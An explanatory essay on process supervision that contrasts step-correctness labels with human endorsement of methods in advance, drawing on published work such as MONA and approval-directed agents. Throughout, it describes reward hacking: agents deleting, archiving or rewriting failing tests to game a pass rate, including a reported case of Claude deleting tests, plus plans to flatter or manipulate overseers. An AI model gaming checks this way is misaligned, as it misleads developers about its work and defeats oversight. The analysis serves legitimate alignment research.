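# Step correctness labels and human endorsement of methods in process supervision

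## What a process label is and the two things it can say

Process supervision trains an AI system on judgements of the individual steps of its work, much as a maths teacher marks every line of a pupil's working. Outcome supervision uses only a judgement of the final result. Researchers train on step judgements because doing so might produce better answers and safer systems. If a person has checked every step, the system should have less room to reach its goals by means nobody would accept. The strength of this safety argument depends on what the person who checked a step has vouched for.

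### From labels to training

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Given a problem, it can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. A step is any unit of the work that gets its own judgement. In arithmetic, a step is usually one line. When the model works as an agent, running commands and editing files for someone, a step may be an action instead.

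In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical score called a reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. People are too slow and expensive to score every attempt, so developers often collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them and score the attempts.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) used a simple version of reinforcement learning. In the process-based variant, the language model generates 96 candidates for the next line of a solution, and the procedure keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This repeats until the solution reaches an answor 15 steps. The language model then trains on the resulting solutions, and the cycle starts again. The most outcome-based variant has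 no reward model. The language model writes whole solutions, and the procedure keeps those with the right final answer.

Between these lies a variant that scores whole solutions with a reward model trained on results. Uesato and colleagues therefore had two kinds of reward model, and the two look the same from outside. Each reads a problem and a partial solution, and after every step it predicts "correct" or "incorrect". They differ in the labels that trained them. For an outcome reward model (ORM), the label after each step records whether the finished solution arrived at the right answer. For a process reward model (PRM), it records whether a human annotator found the steps so far correct. After step *t*, then, the two models estimate different probabilities:

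- ORM: P(the final answer will be right | the problem and steps 1 to *t*)
- PRM: P(steps 1 to *t* are all correct | the problem and steps 1 to *t*)

One solution that Uesato and colleagues print shows the difference. The problem is to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. The model gave the right answer, 12.

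| Step in the model's solution | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| He goes out 3 times a day and changes his mask 2 times on each outing, so 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | correct | correct |
| He uses 6 masks a day, and a day contains "2 days", which makes 6 × 2 = 12 | correct | incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | correct | incorrect |

The outcome label is the same on every line because it depends only on the final answer. The process label changes at the second line, which contains a false statement about days. The last line is also labeled incorrect, even though 12 is the right number, because the process label covers everything written up to that point.

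A solution contains a trace error if it reaches the right answer but has at least one wrong step. Uesato and colleagues chose this example because it was bad, but such errors were common. They appeared in 19.8 per cent of the right-answer solutions from a model trained only on final answers, and in 11.4 per cent of those from a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. The two models got the final answer wrong about equally often (23.5 and 22.3 per cent). The trace error figures are rough because the annotators disagreed a good deal about what counted as an error.

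A reward model can also learn something different from what its labels record. The ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with its own outcome labels only 77 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model to learn than working out the answer and comparing, and they warn that this may be specific to mathematics.

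### What the word "process" leaves open

So far a process label has meant "this step is correct", but process supervision doesn't require that meaning. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) formally defines a PRM as a function that splits a model's complete output into pieces and assigns a number to each. An ORM is the trivial case with only one piece. The definition doesn't specify what the numbers measure.

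Researchers give step labels different meanings. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the term "process reward model" for a model that estimates the probability that a step is correct, but acknowledges in a footnote that other authors use it for models that estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, treats the meaning of a step label as a design choice. One system it describes rates steps for their quality, coherence and alignment, which covers much more than correctness. Two developers who both report using process supervision may therefore have asked their judges quite different questions.

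### Two wordings in one paragraph

OpenAI's announcement *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (31 May 2023) contains both a narrow and a generous reading of a process label. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI says it trained a model by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning". In the next sentence, it says the method also benefits alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, by training the model to produce a chain of thought "that is endorsed by humans". Later, OpenAI calls the endorsed chain of thought a "human-approved process".

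*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024), the research paper behind the announcement, also uses both wordings. It describes a method in which people label "the correctness of each step", and says this method is good for alignment because the model follows a process that humans endorse.

A step correctness label is a judgement that a step is true or follows from what came before. Endorsement in advance is a person's approval of a method before its result is known, for reasons the person understands. Because endorsement concerns what a person would want done, rather than whether a step fits the facts, someone who knew every relevant fact could still withhold it.

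OpenAI measured something narrower than either sentence of the announcement suggests. Lightman and colleagues did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. It stayed fixed and produced up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the reward model picked one. The PRM scored each solution by multiplying its probabilities for the individual steps, so one doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score. (If it gave the first line of the face-mask solution 0.98 and the second 0.05, the solution could score no higher than 0.049.) The PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems and the ORM for 72.4 per cent, while a simple vote for the most common answer was right for 69.6 per cent. This is good evidence that step labels make a reward model better at selecting right answers, but it doesn't show that a model trained on such rewards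 writes reasoning that people endorse. OpenAI inferred that, and the inference depends on what the labels mean.

OpenAI's inference from correctness to endorsement is nearly harmless in mathematics. A reader who has checked every line of a proof and found it correct seldom objects to it on other grounds. Some routes are clumsier than others, and the labelers had some room to mark that, but no valid route harms anyone. Uesato and colleagues had cautioned that mathematics is a favourable case, because bad reasoning there tends to lead to a wrong answer, while in other domains bad behaviour may improve the measured result. They also noted that the contrast between process and outcome applies to any sequence of actions. When the steps are actions, a person can object to one without finding anything false in it.

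### The agent that deletes the failing tests

Programmers keep a test suite, a collection of small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should. Suppose a developer tells an agent to raise the suite's pass rate and gives it access to all the files.

1. The suite contains 50 tests, of which 45 pass, so the pass rate is 90 per cent.
2. The pass rate is the number of passing tests divided by the number of tests in the suite.
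3. Without the five failing tests, the suite would contain 45 tests, all of them passing.
4. The pass rate would then be 100 per cent.
5. The agent deletes the five failing tests.

Steps 1 to 4 are true, and each follows from what the agent has seen or already written, so a labeler who checks only for truth and valid inference finds nothing to mark down. The deletion has exactly the effect predicted in step 4, and the plan gets the best possible outcome label based on the pass rate. But the developer wanted working code and would have refused the plan on reading step 3, before seeing the result.

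In *That time it tried to delete all my tests*, the developer Jesse (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude removed a single check from one of his test files, deleted a whole test file the next day, and the day after that was about to run a command that would have deleted every file with "test" in its name. In his standing instructions, he had compared even one failing test to the failure of the project. When he asked five parallel sessions of the model about the deletions, four gave roughly the same answer, which he paraphrases from memory: if there are no tests, none can fail. Explanations that a model gives on request are weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but the statement is true, and Jesse admits that the logic is hard to fault. He fixed the problem by adding an instruction that losing test coverage is worse than a failing test, which specifies the methods he will accept rather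 than correcting a mistake in the argument.

Developers and researchers call the general pattern reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through behaviour that the designer would reject. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) traces it to proxies, such as passing tests as a stand-in for working code. *ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, opens with the example of deleting failing tests, and *SpecBench* (2026) locates the danger in projects where test results are the agent's only feedback. Process supervision seems the obvious remedy because it puts a judge between the agent and the test score, but whether it works here depends on the question the judge answers. The judge will stop the deletion if asked whether it is an acceptable way to do the job, but not if asked only whether each step is correct.

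Many labelers would mark step 5 as incorrect whatever their instructions, but they would be judging what the developer wants rather than checking the reasoning. An action is not true or false, and this one does achieve the stated target, so marking it incorrect records a judgement of endorsement under the name of correctness. The agent may also have falsely believed that the developer asked for the tests to be deleted, but it never wrote that down, and a labeler who checks statements can only check written ones. A dataset might still contain judgements of endorsement. Finding out requires looking at the instructions and the kind of material the labelers saw, because a "correct" label on a line of algebra does not show how the same person would have labeled a deleted file.

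A person can reject a method even when its written steps contain no errors, and can also endorse one when a step is wrong. The face-mask solution is an example of the second case. It multiplies masks per outing by outings per day and then by the number of days, a method a teacher would approve, but its sentence about two days in a day is false.

Technical papers since 2023 have tended to keep to the narrow description of process labels as judgements of whether a step is correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes PRM800K, the collection of about 800,000 step labels that Lightman and colleagues released, as human judgements of step-level correctness. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a main class of PRMs as models that score step correctness directly. Safety researchers have sometimes asked for a judgement of the plan instead. In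 *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues want the reward to reflect whether a plan seems good to the overseer, the person or model whose judgement supplies the reward, and they bar that judgement from depending on how the plan turned out. A dataset of one kind of label doesn't support an argument based on the other kind unless somebody shows that the two agree in the cases the argument depends on. Do the safety arguments for process supervision need each step to be correct, or do they need a person to approve the method in advance? Which of the two do the existing datasets record?

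## What it means for a step to be correct

Researchers use "correct" in senses that go beyond the two claims in the definition of a step correctness label, so a line of algebra can be correct in one sense and wrong in another.

### A wrong step and a valid step after it

Take the equation 3(x − 2) = x + 8, whose only solution is x = 7. Suppose a model writes:

1. Multiplying out the bracket gives 3x − 6 = x + 8.
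2. Subtracting x from both sides gives 2x − 6 = 8.
3. Adding 6 to both sides gives 2x = 2.
4. Dividing both sides by 2 gives x = 1.
5. The answer is 1.

The mistake is in step 3, where the model added 6 on the left and subtracted it on the right. It should have written 2x = 14. Step 4 adds no mistake of its own, because anyone who accepts 2x = 2 has to accept x = 1. A labeler who marks a step "correct" might mean any of these:

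- The statement is true. (An equation containing x is true if it holds for x = 7.)
- It follows from the earlier steps.
- All steps so far are correct.
- The model can still reach the right answer without undoing the step.
- The step makes progress towards the answer.
- The step is relevant to the problem.

The table applies each reading to the solution and to two other lines the model could have written. One is a remark after step 2 that 8 is a power of 2. The other is a guess, "x = 7", directly under the problem.

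| Line | True | Follows | All correct so far | Right answer in reach | Progress | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Step 3: 2x = 2 | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Step 4: x = 1 | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Step 5: the answer is 1 | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| "8 is a power of 2" | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| The guess "x = 7" | yes | only by a leap | disputable | yes | yes | yes |

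Step 3 counts as relevant because adding 6 to both sides is the right move at that point, even though the model carried it out wrongly.

The guess is harder to classify. The original equation entails x = 7, so in strict logic the guess follows from the problem, as every right answer in mathematics does. A useful test has to depend on whether a reader can check the step. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) therefore separates validity from coherence. A step that skips part of the argument is still valid if someone could eventually deduce it, but it is incoherent because the earlier steps don't supply what it needs. How large a gap is acceptable depends on the reader. Lee and Hockenmaier point to two datasets with different standards for whether a solution needs to include the statement "A part of something is present in that something".

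If the model then substitutes 7 into the equation and gets 15 on both sides, the check justifies the guess. Lightman and colleagues print a solution that uses guess and check this way, and their PRM accepted it. They add that models often falsely claim at this point that a guess works. Labeling the check correctly therefore matters more than how the guess is labeled.

A false step can also lead to a true one. Suppose the problem had asked only whether x is odd or even. After the same mistake, the model could have ended with "x = 1, so x is odd". That conclusion is true, follows from step 4 and gives the right answer. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) has a category for this, "correct conclusion from false premises". With this question, the model could also still reach the right answer after step 3, although step 3 is as wrong as before. Whether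 a model can still reach the right answer therefore depends partly on how easy that answer is to reach by accident. This happens on hard problems too. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark in which the share of right answers with invalid working reached 51.8 per cent on olympiad-level mathematics.

### Four ways to label step 4

Existing datasets differ on step 4. Uesato and colleagues label it incorrect, like everything else after the first major mistake. Lightman and colleagues give it no label, since their labelers stop at the first bad step. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, leave logical correctness undefined for a step that comes after a logically incorrect one. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call a step like this an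 accumulation error, meaning it is valid in itself but rests on at least one incorrect premise.

To find accumulation errors, Mukherjee and colleagues link each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. Step 4's premise is step 3. The remark that 8 is a power of 2 has no premises, so it would still be correct if the model wrote it after step 3. But a labeler asking whether all steps so far are correct would have to reject it there.

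Model judges often miss such errors. On wrong-answer solutions to school word problems, GPT-4o (a 2024 OpenAI model) recognised 13.2 per cent of the accumulation errors when given the whole solution so far, and 44.9 per cent when given only the premises it had picked out itself. In both set-ups it recognised about 95 per cent of the correct steps. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the misses to a general bias towards calling steps correct. Another model wrote the reference labels, and people who checked 71 of them by hand disputed 5. The exact percentages should therefore be treated with some caution, but that error rate is far too low to explain the gap.

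Self-correction is a problem for all of these schemes. Suppose the model adds a sixth step: "With x = 1 the left side is −3 and the right side is 9, so I made a mistake." This step is true and probably the most useful line in the solution, but it must still be labeled incorrect if the label covers "all steps so far". Lee and Hockenmaier warn that existing metrics don't suit the long reasoning of newer models, which includes hesitation and backtracking, and they expect passages like this to score badly.

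### Scoring several qualities at once

Several groups score different qualities of a step separately instead of giving a single verdict. Jacovi and colleagues did this for REVEAL, a collection of 1,002 model answers to general-knowledge questions, most of which need facts from outside the problem. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ReasonEval, a model that scores mathematical steps. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether PRMs detect different kinds of error. For *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked teachers to judge steps on qualities other than correctness. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) uses a model to rate whole solutions on four scales from 1 to 5.

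| Work | Categories |
|---|---|
| Jacovi and colleagues (REVEAL) | Relevance: relevant, irrelevant. Step type: attribution, logical, both. Attribution to a source: fully attributable, partially attributable, contradictory, unsupported. Logical correctness: correct, incorrect |
| Xia and colleagues (ReasonEval) | Positive, neutral, negative; from these, validity and redundancy |
| Song and colleagues (PRMBench) | Simplicity: non-redundancy, non-circular logic. Soundness: empirical soundness, step consistency, domain consistency, confidence invariance. Sensitivity: prerequisite sensitivity, deception resistance, multi-solution consistency |
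| Lee and Hockenmaier | Groundedness, validity, coherence, utility |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Correct, native error (mathematical error or logical inconsistency), accumulation error |
| Do and colleagues | Relevance and coherence, alongside existing labels for correctness |
| *Filtered Reasoning Score* | Faithfulness, utility, coherence, factuality |

REVEAL separates facts from inferences most thoroughly. In one of its examples, a model gives a wrong figure for the population of Texas and a slightly lower one for California, then concludes that Texas has more people. The annotators who judge logic assume that every stated fact is true, so they pass the conclusion. A separate task checks the figures against Wikipedia. Annotators passed 1,063 of the 1,250 logical steps, but only 200 of the 1,002 answers were correct at every step. Much of the shortfall comes from the factual checks, where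 "unsupported" can mean only that three paragraphs of Wikipedia neither confirmed nor contradicted the claim.

People found these judgements difficult. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, REVEAL's annotators had an agreement of 0.49 on factual steps and 0.46 on logical ones. Jacovi and colleagues moved 18 per cent of the answers to a separate set because each had at least one step on which no three of the five annotators chose the same label.

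Labeling schemes would treat the remark that 8 is a power of 2 differently. It would be irrelevant in REVEAL, where irrelevant steps don't invalidate an answer. Xia and colleagues would treat it as neutral, since they define a redundant step as one that is valid but not useful. PRMBench treats redundancy as an error that a PRM should detect. Models are poor at detecting redundancy. ReasonEval's best version scored 92.8 at separating invalid steps from valid ones, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, but no version scored above 72.2 for redundant steps. On PRMBench, open-source PRMs averaged 51.7 for simplicity and 60.0 for soundness, compared with 81.0 and 84.3 for people. The PRMBench results are from early 2025, and GPT-4o planted most of the errors. Mukherjee and colleagues found that models spot planted errors more easily than natural ones, so the PRMs may have done worse on real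 mistakes.

Do and colleagues offer some evidence that relevance and coherence provide information beyond correctness. Among solutions with at least one incorrect step, 52 per cent of those in which every step was relevant and coherent reached the right answer, compared with 24 per cent of the others. The sample included only about fifty solutions with an incorrect step, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

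None of these schemes measures whether a person would want the step taken, though some of the names suggest it. "Deception resistance" in PRMBench means noticing a statement that someone has subtly altered, and has nothing to do with whether a model is honest with its user. "Utility" in Lee and Hockenmaier's survey comes closest to a judgement of method, but it measures only how far a step helps to reach the correct final answer. The survey defines it either as belonging to a known correct solution or as raising the estimated chance of a correct answer, and the second definition requires no human judgement of the step.

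### Combining step scores by multiplication

To choose between solutions, developers usually multiply the step probabilities, as Lightman and colleagues did. If a PRM gives the first three steps of the algebra solution 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2, their product is

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.171

so the PRM sees about a 17 per cent chance that all three are correct. In general, for steps 1 to *n*,

P(all steps correct) = P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct | step 1 correct) × … × P(step *n* correct | all earlier steps correct)

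The multiplication is exact only if each factor is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues roughly meets this condition, because labeling stopped at the first bad step and the model learned to judge steps that follow correct ones. Each score from the PRM of Uesato and colleagues already covers all the steps so far, so its scores for the same solution would be 0.95, 0.855 and 0.171. Multiplying them would count the earlier steps more than once and give 0.139.

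Multiplying the steps' probabilities of being correct puts long solutions at a disadvantage. Five steps at 0.98 each give 0.904, while twenty give 0.668, although no step in the longer solution is more doubtful. Lightman and colleagues note this bias and also tried using the lowest step score, which would be 0.98 for both solutions. They also tested counting neutral steps, which are correct but make no progress, as either correct or incorrect. The four combinations of these choices solved between 77.4 and 78.2 per cent of the test problems, so the choices made little difference to picking right answers in mathematics.

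A larger limitation is that multiplying the step scores can't add information they lack. Suppose a PRM gives each of the five steps in the plan to delete the failing tests a probability of 0.99. The plan then scores 0.951, higher than most honest attempts at a difficult repair would. The score doesn't reflect that the developer wanted working code, that the plan deletes tests instead of repairing the code, or that five fewer tests remain to catch future bugs. Using the lowest step score instead wouldn't help, since that is 0.99.

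### Steps that are neither true nor false

Some steps can't be true or false because they propose a method instead of making a claim. An example is "Try induction." In a proof by induction, one proves a claim for the first number and then shows that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. "Induction will work here" is a prediction that could be wrong, but "Try induction" is only a proposal. A labeler has to judge it by another sense of "correct", such as whether it is relevant or makes progress. Asking whether the model can still reach the right answer tells the labeler almost nothing, because the model can always drop induction and try something else.

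An agent's actions raise the same difficulty. For example, an agent working for a doctor might type a patient's full name and symptoms into a web search and find the right diagnosis. It is unclear what it would mean to call that search correct.

Correctness could mean that the search took place as the agent reported. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends mechanical checks of validity wherever possible, such as replaying an agent's tool calls (the commands it sends to other programs). Replaying the search would catch an agent that had invented its results. The same check on the test-deleting agent would only confirm the undisputed fact that it removed five files.

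Calling a step correct could also mean that the beliefs behind it are true, or that it achieves its aim. The search meets both standards, because the patient has those symptoms and the search found the diagnosis. Like the deletion of the tests, the search is correct on every reading so far, but the doctor would have forbidden it.

The readings of "correct" are less dependable for agents than for algebra, partly because some actions can't be undone. A model can cross out a wrong line of algebra without doing any harm, so whether it could reach the right answer without undoing the step is a reasonable test of how bad the step is. But an agent's action can do permanent harm even when the right answer is still easy to reach. If an agent includes a patient's name in a web search, nobody can withdraw it from the search company's records, and if it deletes a file, there may be no backup.

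Actions also change the facts that later steps describe, whereas writing "x = 1" doesn't change the value of x. The sentence "every test in the suite passes" is false before an agent deletes the failing tests and true afterwards, so a labeler who checks it against the altered files will find it correct.

A last possibility is to call an action correct if it follows a written rule, such as "never delete a test" or "never send a patient's name outside the hospital". A labeler, or even a simple program, could check this reliably, and such rules would stop both agents. But a rule has to exist before the action, and it covers only what its author thought of. An agent forbidden to delete a test might rewrite it to always pass. To mark that action incorrect, someone has to judge whether the method is acceptable when no rule mentions it.

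## What it means to endorse a method in advance

The developer needs no written rule to refuse a plan that rewrites a test so that it always passes, because she knows what the tests are for. If she had approved a plan instead, her approval would count as endorsement in advance under four conditions:

- She judged a method, either a whole plan or an action seen as part of one.
- She gave the verdict herself. Nobody worked out what she would have decided under better conditions.
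- She didn't know how this attempt would turn out, though she may have known everything else about the situation.
- She could see why the method should work, and she accepted that way of getting the result.

To endorse a method in advance, a person must both see why it should work and accept its use. The doctor whose agent typed a patient's name into a web search could see how the search might find the diagnosis, but he would still forbid it. A manager who approves every plan without seeing why any of them should work doesn't endorse their methods either.

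People often trust a method because they understand how it works, even when they can't yet check its results. Ought, a research organisation that builds an AI research assistant, gave several examples in an April 2022 post. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. NASA released the telescope's first full-colour images three months after the post. Archaeologists trust their dates for the first stone tools because they can reason about the age of the surrounding sediment, although nobody will ever be able to check those dates against the true answer.

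Ought also sketches a procedure someone could follow to find out whether iron supplements would help them. They decide exactly what question to ask, search for papers and keep only randomised trials or analyses of several such trials. They discard studies with a high risk of bias or with participants unlike themselves, and summarise the rest. If nothing remains, they loosen the question and search again. Ought admits this is far from a great process, but a reader can judge its strengths and weaknesses without knowing whether iron helps.

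### Judging an action before anyone carries it out

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2014 that an AI system could choose its actions by predicting this kind of verdict. He called such systems approval-directed agents. *Abstract approval-direction*, a later essay of his on the website Arbital, gives the rule in a line. The agent picks the action *a* with the highest *V(a)*, where

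*V(a)* = how good an action the human operator would judge *a* to be, on reflection

The more familiar design gives the agent a function *U* that scores outcomes, and the agent picks the action it expects to lead to the best one. In an extreme example that Christiano borrows, an agent that wants an accurate picture of its user might consider taking the user's brain apart for information. A designer who relies on *U* must have made sure that *U* penalizes this. With *V*, the agent only has to predict that the user would refuse, which is easy.

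A verdict on an action still depends on what the judge expects it to lead to. In *Act based agents*, another Arbital essay, Christiano gives the example of a chess player, who might have a view on a move itself (castling looks best), on its consequences (she doesn't want to lose the bishop), on the game (she wants to win) or on what winning would bring, up to a fulfilling life. Christiano isn't sure where on this scale the important difference lies. Endorsement in advance is easier to distinguish because it depends on timing. The player may approve of castling because she expects it to make her king safer later, but she gives her verdict before her opponent replies.

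Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, shows in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* how strange an agent would be if it cared only about such verdicts. He imagines an employee who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end just before he presses Send, and that his boss will then judge whether sending it would have been right for the project. Since the employee believes nobody will receive the email, he has reason to think about the recipient's reaction only so far as his boss might foresee it and have an opinion about it.

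The version of process-based supervision that Byrnes learned from Holden Karnofsky, who got the idea mainly from Christiano, doesn't limit how much an AI system thinks out of sight. Byrnes had at first assumed that it must. A system may think for five hours in a way no human can follow and then propose an email. This still counts as process-based supervision if the system had no internet access or human contact in those hours, because people can judge the proposal before anything happens in the world.

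Endorsement in advance requires the judge to have good reasons of her own for approving a proposal, which may differ from the reasons that led the system to make it. Ought also wants people to understand the system's reasoning, including how the system divides up a task, and it wants “direct supervision of reasoning steps”.

### How much the judge has to know

Judging an action takes less knowledge than judging a whole future. In *Abstract approval-direction*, an AI system has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If the available evidence suggests an 80 per cent chance that the diamond is in box A, an overseer with the same evidence should approve of opening A, even if the diamond is in B. Christiano argues that to guide the system well enough, a person needs to know everything the system knows but does not need to know more. To rate whole futures, by contrast, a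 person might first have to work out what kind of society humanity wants to live in.

The words "on reflection" in Christiano's formula leave open who is judging. The judge could be the operator after an hour's thought, or an idealised version of her who has unlimited time and isn't prone to mistakes. The idealised judge can't supply training data. Christiano notes that developers who train on human verdicts need a real person to do the reflecting, perhaps over a week of work with help from existing AI systems. He calls it a big open question whether that person would then be well enough informed. Endorsement in advance is an actual person's verdict, so it can be wrong.

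Sometimes the judge can't reach a verdict. Byrnes returned to approval-directed agents in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026). IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's scheme for building such agents, and Byrnes doesn't expect it to work very well. He imagines a system that is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase that stands for any idea the overseer has no concepts for. Under the policy in *Act based agents*, the system doesn't take an action if people can't understand how it serves their goals. Training on endorsement therefore treats "I can't tell" like "no", and it excludes good plans that nobody can follow, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder.

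### Preferences, imitation and hindsight

Much of the human feedback used to train chatbots consists of preferences, where a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. A developer who has to choose between a plan to delete five tests and one to delete all fifty will pick the five, although she endorses neither. She could show that she rejects both only if doing nothing were also an option. People also usually compare finished outputs, and two identical programs can come from methods that the developer would judge quite differently.

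Imitation differs from endorsement because a person can approve of something she would never have thought of. Christiano's Arbital essay on act-based agents distinguishes a system that takes the action the user would tell it to take from one that takes the action the user would most approve of. Suppose a programmer would normally patch a faulty function and continue in her usual way, expecting a result worth 6 out of 10. An agent proposes replacing the function with one from a well-tested library. She hadn't thought of this, but she would expect an 8 if she continued from there. An agent trained to imitate her patches the function, while an agent trained on her estimates replaces it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if such estimates are accurate and training works perfectly, the agent trained on them earns at least as much reward as the expert would.

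A person who approves of a plan in hindsight has seen the result, and by then the agent may have changed her as well as the world. Byrnes gives the example of a plan to "brainwash the human". The overseer would approve of it afterwards, but she rejects it beforehand, while her judgement is intact.

Hindsight has an advantage, because the judge learns about consequences she failed to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues cite Liang and colleagues (2025), who show overseers the simulated outcomes of an AI system's actions to discourage it from telling users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues give up this advantage and leave single bad actions, such as one flattering reply, to other safety methods.

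### Ought's business adviser

Ought applies the contrast between foresight and hindsight to a system that advises a company on trades, product launches and hiring. It describes three versions:

- The outcome-based adviser learns from business returns or other long-term measures, so it learns actions that look good in hindsight.
- The process-based adviser imitates actions that look good to a human supervisor in foresight. The supervisor has AI tools for a thorough evaluation beforehand.
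- The adviser in between also imitates actions that people chose in advance. When several look about equally good, it uses a model's predictions of long-term results to pick one.

The process-based adviser combines imitation with endorsement, since the supervisor's approval determines what it copies. The version in between is harder to classify. Suppose the supervisor considers ten plans for a launch and finds four equally good, and the model picks the one it predicts will bring the most sales. She has endorsed the plan, but she doesn't know why the model favoured it. She might have objected if she had known that the extra sales would come from customers who mistake the product for a rival's.

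If the supervisor approves a list of only four plans, the model has little room to do harm. If the list had four hundred, the model would be doing most of the choosing. A company would have a reason to lengthen the list because, as Ought concedes, training a whole system on a single measure almost always improves its score on that measure.

### Six ways to construct approval

MONA, the training method proposed by Farquhar and colleagues, turns approval into a number and adds it to whatever the action earns immediately:

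reward for an action = immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Suppose the developer's agent could rewrite the code that handles dates as a first step in fixing five failing tests. No further test passes yet, so the immediate reward is 0, but she thinks the rewrite will help and gives it an approval of 0.7, for a total score of 0.7. Deleting the five tests would bring the pass rate to 100 per cent, for an immediate reward of 1. If her disapproval counts as −0.5, the deletion scores 0.5, which is less than the rewrite. If it counts as only −0.2, the deletion scores 0.8 and training reinforces it. Her disapproval therefore has to be strong enough to bring the deletion's score below the rewrite's.

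The estimate can come from different places. Farquhar and colleagues list six, roughly from the safest to the least safe. For the rewrite of the date code they would work like this:

1. The developer predicts how she would finish the repair herself after the rewrite, and approves if the rewrite would help her. This gives up every plan that she couldn't complete.
2. She predicts how useful the rewrite will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. More plans can pass, because judging a plan is easier than producing and executing one. She gives up the assurance that she could have done the work herself. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases.
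3. She delegates the prediction to a research team, or to a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen. A plan now has to make sense only to them, so she gives up her own understanding of it. If the traders bet on the pass rate, they will back an agent that seems about to delete tests, and they have no reason to warn her.
4. She finishes the repair after the agent's action, in a simulator or in reality, and the reward she achieves determines the approval. The label is no longer result-blind. This still blocks tricks that she would almost never complete, but not those that she might complete without noticing. An agent could write "obsolete, safe to remove" above the failing tests, and if she then removed them, it would get the credit for the higher pass rate.
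5. The agent finishes the repair in a simulator, and the overseer bases the approval on what happens there. This gives up the human's part in the work as well. The remaining protection is that the agent can't learn to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.
6. The agent finishes the repair in the real world, and the overseer computes the approval from the final reward, as ordinary reinforcement learning would. Nothing of MONA's benefit remains.

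Farquhar and colleagues place these on a spectrum by how much they depend on results. The definition of endorsement in advance separates the first three from the rest. In the first two, the overseer gives a verdict before the result exists. In the third, the research team or the traders might endorse the plan, but the developer merely trusts their judgment. From the fourth onwards, approval depends on something that happened after the action, even if only in a simulator.

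The first two constructions can also fall short of endorsement if the overseer predicts only progress towards the stated goal. A developer who asked for a higher pass rate can honestly predict that deleting the tests will achieve it. Daniel Filan (2025), introducing a podcast interview with MONA researcher David Lindner, describes the approval more broadly, as "a human's sense of whether those actions are generally good". The developer would reject the deletion if she were asked whether it was generally good.

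### Three questions to ask of a label

Whatever name a dataset gives its labels, three questions help to establish what they record:

- Did the judge assess a single step or a method?
- Did the judge check correctness or give approval?
- Is the label result-blind?

A person can approve every step an agent takes without approving its method. Suppose an agent moves five failing tests to a folder called "archive", and the developer, who sees only this action, approves of the tidying. The next day the agent changes the settings so that the test suite skips the archive, and she approves again because the suite now runs faster. Together the two actions have the same effect on the pass rate as deleting the tests, and she would have refused if she had seen the whole plan.

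If the instructions required the labeler to pass steps that were true and valid but unwanted, her labels concern correctness rather than approval.

A label can fail to be result-blind in two ways. The judge may know the result, like a teacher who marks algebra with the answer key beside her. Or a program may compute the label from results, as with a rollout label, which depends on how often continuations from a step reach the right answer. A label can still be result-blind if the judge predicts the result. For example, a teacher who solves the problem herself while marking uses only the problem and the student's work.

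Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A teacher who checks a line of algebra without the answer key labels it without knowing the result, but she has only checked whether it is correct. A manager who praises how a product was launched after seeing the sales figures approves of a method, but not in advance.

### Correct, endorsed, both or neither

The table shows one hard case for each combination of correctness and endorsement.

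| | Endorsed in advance | Not endorsed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| **All steps correct** | An agent opens box A because the evidence gives it an 80 per cent chance of holding the diamond. The diamond is in box B. | An agent has to write tests for a program that recognises isosceles triangles. It writes ten correct tests, and the right answer to each is "yes". |
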